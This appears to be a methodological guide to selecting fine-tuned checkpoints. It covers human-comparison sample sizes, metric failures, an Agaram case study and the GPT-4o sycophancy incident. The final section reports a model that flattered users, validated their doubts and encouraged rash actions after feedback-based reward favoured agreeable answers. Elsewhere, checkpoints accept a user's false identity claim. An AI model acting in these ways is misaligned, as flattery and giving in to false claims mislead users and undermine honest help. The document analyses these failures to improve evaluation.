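The team should also record the selection gap between the metric's top-ranked checkpoint and the raters' top-ranked checkpoint. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of prompts across random samples of test questions, and finds that even fairly high rank correlations don't guarantee a stable choice of the best prompt. The choice of the best checkpoint could easily be unstable in the same way.

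Changing the model family calls for a new check, because loss is a poorer guide to quality across families than within one. Across O'Neill and colleagues' nine untuned models, the correlation between loss and graded quality was only −0.35. A new check is also worthwhile after changing the number of epochs or the decoding method.

### How many comparisons people need to make

Suppose raters compare answers from two checkpoints, and one checkpoint's answers win with probability p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a team needs about

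n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. For a 55% win rate, the top of the fraction is 1.95 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 780. Larger differences need far fewer:

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 75% | 29 | 38 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, about 114, for a 65% win rate and a 90% chance of detection.

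A shortlist of five contains ten pairs, so comparing each pair separately would take 7,800 comparisons, or 260 hours at two minutes each. Having raters rank all five answers to the same prompt is much more efficient, because each ranking gives one comparison for every pair. The team then needs 780 rankings, and raters read 3,900 answers instead of 15,600.

Judging in two rounds further reduces how much raters have to read. They could rank all five checkpoints on 100 prompts, then compare the top two on 780 new prompts, reading 2,060 answers in total. The first round may eliminate the best checkpoint, but probably only if another is nearly as good. The second round needs new prompts because the top two probably did well in the first round partly by luck.

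Testing ten pairs also gives ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk below 5%, the team can use a threshold of 0.5% for each pair, which raises the requirement from 780 to about 1,330 rankings. Ties also add to the total. If raters see no difference a quarter of the time, the team needs 1,040 comparisons to get 780 with a winner.

Many human evaluations are much smaller than this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 generated texts and notes that good models differ less often and more subtly, so telling them apart takes more judgments. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) found that validation loss did not identify their best checkpoint, so they chose by performance on 100 held-out questions. With 100 pairwise comparisons, a team has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the win rate is about 64% or more.

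### When fewer ratings are enough

If the finalists are very different, a small study will show it. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For half of the pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, about 26 decisive votes were enough to detect the difference. But Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Checkpoints from one training run will also usually be much more alike than two different chatbots.

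A team also needs fewer ratings if it only has to choose a checkpoint, not prove that one is better. If the better checkpoint has a true win rate of 55%, it will come out ahead about 84% of the time with 100 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 270. When the choice is wrong, the loss is small because the two are close. Ten comparisons are too few even for this, since the better checkpoint would come out ahead only 62% of the time.

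It may also help to collect more ratings on the prompts where the checkpoints differ. If two checkpoints differ mainly in how they handle ambiguous requests, most ratings of other prompts do little to distinguish them. Lee shows that a small screening round can find the useful prompts and make the remaining ratings more informative, but only if the differences are concentrated in a few types of prompt. In open-ended chat the differences are usually spread out, and then choosing prompts more carefully can't make up for having too few ratings.

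Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the required number. In the paper's example, one chatbot wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies a full study of about 731. But that result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the right number could be under 70, or there could be no difference to find. It is safer to calculate the number from the smallest difference that would matter, as in step 1.

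If a study is too small and finds nothing, the team should call it underpowered, not conclude that the checkpoints are equally good.

### Signs that the metric has stopped informing

**The scores are close together.** A team can check for this by recomputing the scores on random resamples of the held-out examples and seeing whether the ranking changes. After Kumaresan and colleagues' first round of fine-tuning, the held-out losses for epochs 1, 2 and 3 were 1.096, 1.093 and 1.093. Kimi K3 slightly favoured the first epoch, rating 52, 48 and 45 of 100 replies usable. Kumaresan, whose first language is Tamil, then read answers to 30 prompts from the first and third epochs without knowing which was which, and preferred the third by 17 to 8, with five ties. Neither difference was statistically significant, so choosing epoch 3 was reasonable but close to arbitrary.

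**Seeds differ in behaviour but not in score.** The Agaram team trained two models on the same data with different seeds. Their English-to-Tamil translations overlapped with reference translations almost equally (56.7 and 56.5 chrF), but the judge rated 36.7% of one model's chat replies usable and 42.7% of the other's. Some of that gap may be noise in the judge's grades. A team that sees a larger or repeated gap should add a direct test of the behaviour and include several seeds among the candidates.

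**Loss and output quality move apart.** A team can detect this by generating answers from a few checkpoints spread across the run. In another Agaram run, chat improved as the loss rose, but translation got worse:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out loss | 1.076 | 1.090 | 1.131 |
| Usable chat replies out of 100 | 40.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 |
| English-to-Tamil chrF | 51.2 | 47.3 | 47.6 |

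The checkpoint with the lowest loss was the best at translation and the worst at chat. Translation supplied only 1.4% of the training signal, so the average loss could hardly have tracked translation quality.

The overlap score needed checking too. At epoch 1, 808 of the 1,012 translations ran past the end of the sentence into another example. Cutting off the extra text raised that checkpoint's score to 53.8, but epoch 3's only to 48.6. Much of the epoch 1 model's problem was therefore its failure to stop after the translation, whereas by epoch 3 the model had become worse at translating.

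### Agaram: no checkpoint met the rule

For the final Agaram run, the team wrote its selection rule before starting the pilot experiments. A checkpoint was eligible if it met all of these conditions:

- its chrF score was no more than 1 point below that of an earlier model, which the public had already tried, in both translation directions
- it made no mistakes on a set of questions about its identity or on a set of messages from people in distress
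- it used tools at least as well as the earlier model

Among the eligible checkpoints, the team would take the earliest one within 2 points of the best chat score.

Every checkpoint from step 150 onward passed the translation and tool requirements, so the team chose between the later candidates using the behaviour checks rather than the imitation metric. The step 200 checkpoint had the highest chat score in the final comparison (48.3) but failed on both identity and distress messages. Every checkpoint the team compared from step 700 to the end of the run failed a single identity question, by accepting a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model.

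No checkpoint was eligible, so the team waived that question and chose step 700, which had a chat score of 46.0. The team decided this after seeing the scores, and the waiver changed the result from "release nothing" to "release step 700". It didn't favour one late checkpoint over another, since they all had the same fault, and the earlier public model had failed seven identity questions. A better rule would have separated essential requirements from desirable ones and specified what to do if every candidate failed.

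Kimi K3 then compared step 700 with two earlier models on 100 prompts that no model had seen. The rule required a net preference (the percentage of judgments favouring step 700 minus the percentage favouring the other model) of at least 10 points over each earlier model, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Step 700 beat the public model by 30 points, with an interval of 14.5 to 45.0. It led the model from the three-epoch run in the table above by only 3 points, with an interval of −12.5 to 18.5.

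Step 700 therefore failed the test, but the team released it anyway. This may well have been the right decision, because step 700 translated much better than the three-epoch model, at 56.9 chrF compared with 47.6. The test was also too small for its threshold. The team had planned 200 prompts but had time to write only 100. They estimated that a model would need a lead of about 17 points for the interval to exclude zero, so a model with a true advantage of 10 points would usually have failed.

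No person rated the answers in this final comparison. Kumaresan and colleagues list the waiver, the smaller test and the release decision among five departures from their plans, so readers can see where the team used judgement instead of following the rules.

### GPT-4o: good numbers outweighed testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

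In this case, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, then gave the model to a small share of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These were not imitation metrics. The offline results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but their more specific concerns were about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

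OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts and finished releasing the update on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The potential audience was large, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User ratings are a form of human judgement, but here they weren't independent of training. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the added reward probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much.

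The testers were right, but that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, and a team that stopped every release over a vague concern might release very little. A selection rule could instead require a follow-up test whenever an expert objects. In this case, the testers could have described what felt wrong, and other raters could have compared the old and new models blind on conversations where a user was angry, mistaken or about to do something rash.

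OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some users opt in to trying certain models before release.
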